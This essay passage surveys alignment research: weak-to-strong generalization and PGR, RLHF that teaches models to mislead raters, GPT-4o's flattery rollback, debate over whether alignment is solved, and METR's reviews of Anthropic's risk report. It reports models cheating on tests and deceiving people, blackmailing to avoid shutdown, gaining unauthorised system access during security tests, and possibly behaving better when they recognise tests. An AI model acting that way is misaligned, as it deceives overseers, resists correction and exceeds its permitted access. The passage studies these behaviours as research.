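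They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, and treated its score as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 75%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero. The measure is relative, so a high PGR doesn't mean that the student is reliable, and the student in this example is still wrong a quarter of the time.

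A large model can be more accurate than the small model whose answers it learns from. Suppose the small model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and gets 40 out of 100 wrong at random. The large model can already tell praise from complaint. That distinction fits the labels better than any other pattern it might find, and the 40 mistakes follow no pattern it could learn. It may therefore end up sorting nearly all the reviews correctly. If the small model's mistakes were all on sarcastic reviews, they would follow a simple rule, and the large model could learn that rule too.

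Burns and colleagues found that students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when supervisor and student were close in size |
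| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The last task had the worst results, and it is the closest to how developers train chatbots, because reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on a model that predicts people's preferences. The researchers concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

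Simple changes improved some of the results. On the language tasks, an extra term in the training rewarded the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when that prediction contradicted the supervisor's label. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change relies on the student's confident predictions being mostly right, and it did not help on every dataset. For chess, training in stages worked better, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one. This made little difference on the language tasks and none on the preference task.

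The experiments also gave some support to the fear of human simulators. With unlimited data and training, a student should learn to copy its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, which would bring the PGR down to zero. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training went on. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points to the PGR on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but identifying that moment required the correct answers. However, larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

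Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the analogy with human supervisors may fail. First, a large model probably has no ready-made concept of what a much smaller model would say, which makes the smaller model hard to imitate, but it has a very good concept of what people would say. People's mistakes also tend to follow patterns, such as the trust in longer and more confident answers that Steyvers and colleagues measured, and patterned mistakes are the easiest for a student model to learn. The experiment may therefore underestimate the danger of imitation.

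Second, the students had already read human text in which people perform similar tasks, which made the right answers easier to elicit. Knowledge that no person has would not appear in that text, and might be harder to elicit. Both differences make the experiment easier than the real problem, so its failures are more informative than its successes, and the 10% on the preference task is the most worrying result.

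### Later attempts to do without a competent supervisor

Theorists have since worked out some of the conditions for success. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well a student can do, which depend mainly on the supervisor and on the quantity that training optimises. The supervisor must be fairly accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. For tasks that predict a quantity instead of a category, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. People could measure that disagreement without knowing any right answers, but they would still need to know that the assumptions hold, because the student might disagree when it is the one that is wrong.

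In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models without a supervisor's labels. Their method has the model label a set of examples itself, and searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On tasks such as checking mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. The method doesn't work for concepts that aren't salient to the model, such as one person's preference for poems about the sun. It also wouldn't clearly distinguish the two reporters in the vault example, since an account of what people believe can be fairly consistent too.

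ARC now takes a different approach to the problem. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes a plan to follow how a model's structure develops during training and use that structure to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically. This calculation might not require any examples of failure, whereas ordinary testing would take far too many trials to rule out very rare failures, and testers would have to recognise the failures they saw.

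Winer calls this a hoped-for pipeline and lists what ARC still needs for it. The last step is to train the model so that its estimated failure rate falls. That step would need great care, for the same reason that training on raters' approval does. If the estimate is too low for certain kinds of model, training will tend to produce those kinds.

### What training on approval does to the raters

An earlier study by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), directly tested how training models for approval affects people's judgments of their answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) People had only a few minutes to judge each answer, which was either a response to a question about a long passage or a solution to a programming problem. After the models were trained, people approved of more of their answers, but the answers were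 not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 65 answers in 100, and 31% of those are wrong. If training raises their approval of wrong answers by 24 points and changes nothing else, they approve 77 in 100, and 42% of those are wrong. A developer who watched only the approval rate would see progress, even though the model is still right half the time. The study's raters had little time, and the effect should be smaller for developers who employ specialists and give them longer, but more time helps only raters who know enough to use it.

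Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Users in trials before the release seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Users gave honest ratings of single answers, but the fault was in the pattern across many answers. People noticed the flattery quickly because anyone can recognise it once there is enough of it, but a subtle error about drug interactions could go unnoticed for much longer.

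The software engineer Lopopolo (2026), in *Aligned to whom?*, suspects that models already have many such errors. He thinks they write needlessly defensive code because non-experts rewarded it during training. He offers no data, and rewards from automatic tests could encourage the same habit, since defensive code is less likely to crash. But he can see these flaws only because he is an expert programmer, so he sensibly trusts models less in accounting and law, where he would miss similar flaws.

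Developers can avoid raters' mistakes by rewarding answers that a computer can check. But many tasks have no such check, and Kirchner and colleagues found that training with one can make solutions hard for people to follow.

### Optimists and doubters in 2026

Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave *Alignment is not solved* (2026) the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". He writes that he was getting nervous in early 2025, because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people, but that by the end of the year he was more optimistic than ever. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving in an invented situation and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved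 too. In Anthropic's tests, fairly simple extra training almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail to avoid being shut down.

Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure available. He says the main limitation is that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what today's models produce. When people no longer can, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks that lack clear right answers. It made little progress and doesn't really know why.

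He still proposes the 2023 plan, which is to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that they can trust to do it. People would then not have to align a superintelligence themselves. He expects them to be able to check the model's work because it is in their own field, and he adds that researchers can already measure progress in much of that field, for example with PGR. But calculating PGR requires a ceiling, which requires correct labels, so researchers can calculate it only for questions that somebody can answer. They want to know whether a high PGR on those questions carries over to questions that nobody can answer.

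The *FindTheFlaws* tests showed that experts also miss a lot in their own fields. A commenter on Leike's post argued that science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, and that if copies of one model do most of the research, they might all make the same ones. Leike replied that for some time people will still evaluate the important results, and can correct errors that keep recurring. AI judges' mistakes overlap, which suggests that the commenter's worry is realistic and that catching shared errors would depend heavily on people's evaluation.

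Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some people have become much more optimistic about AI safety. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in the field because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Optimists argue that models learn to understand human values from human text, and that progress has been gradual enough for people to learn from failures. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because the predictor in the vault also understands where the diamond is, but training may still make it do what will please its supervisors rather than act on what it knows.

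The doubters mostly agree that today's models behave fairly well. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that many methods start to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute said in the outlet's other article that good behaviour in a chatbot is "very little evidence" about a more capable system working independently. The researchers Transformer asked had no agreed test for deciding whether a model was trustworthy enough to do alignment research.

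So the two sides disagree less about present models than about what those models' behaviour predicts about future ones. Users face the same question when they see a few good answers, but prediction is harder here because the next model differs from the one tested. Events since January have given the doubters some support. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that a model can have serious faults despite a good auditing score, though not how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, because the testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

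### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" in February and raised that estimate to "low" in August.

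Anthropic argues in the report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from lesser misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and behave better in them.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left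 out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and with more access they might have found stronger evidence of alignment, or more problems. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

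Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, people don't need to know what it wants or understands, but they will once it improves, which may be soon. In November, after a separate assessment with much wider access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
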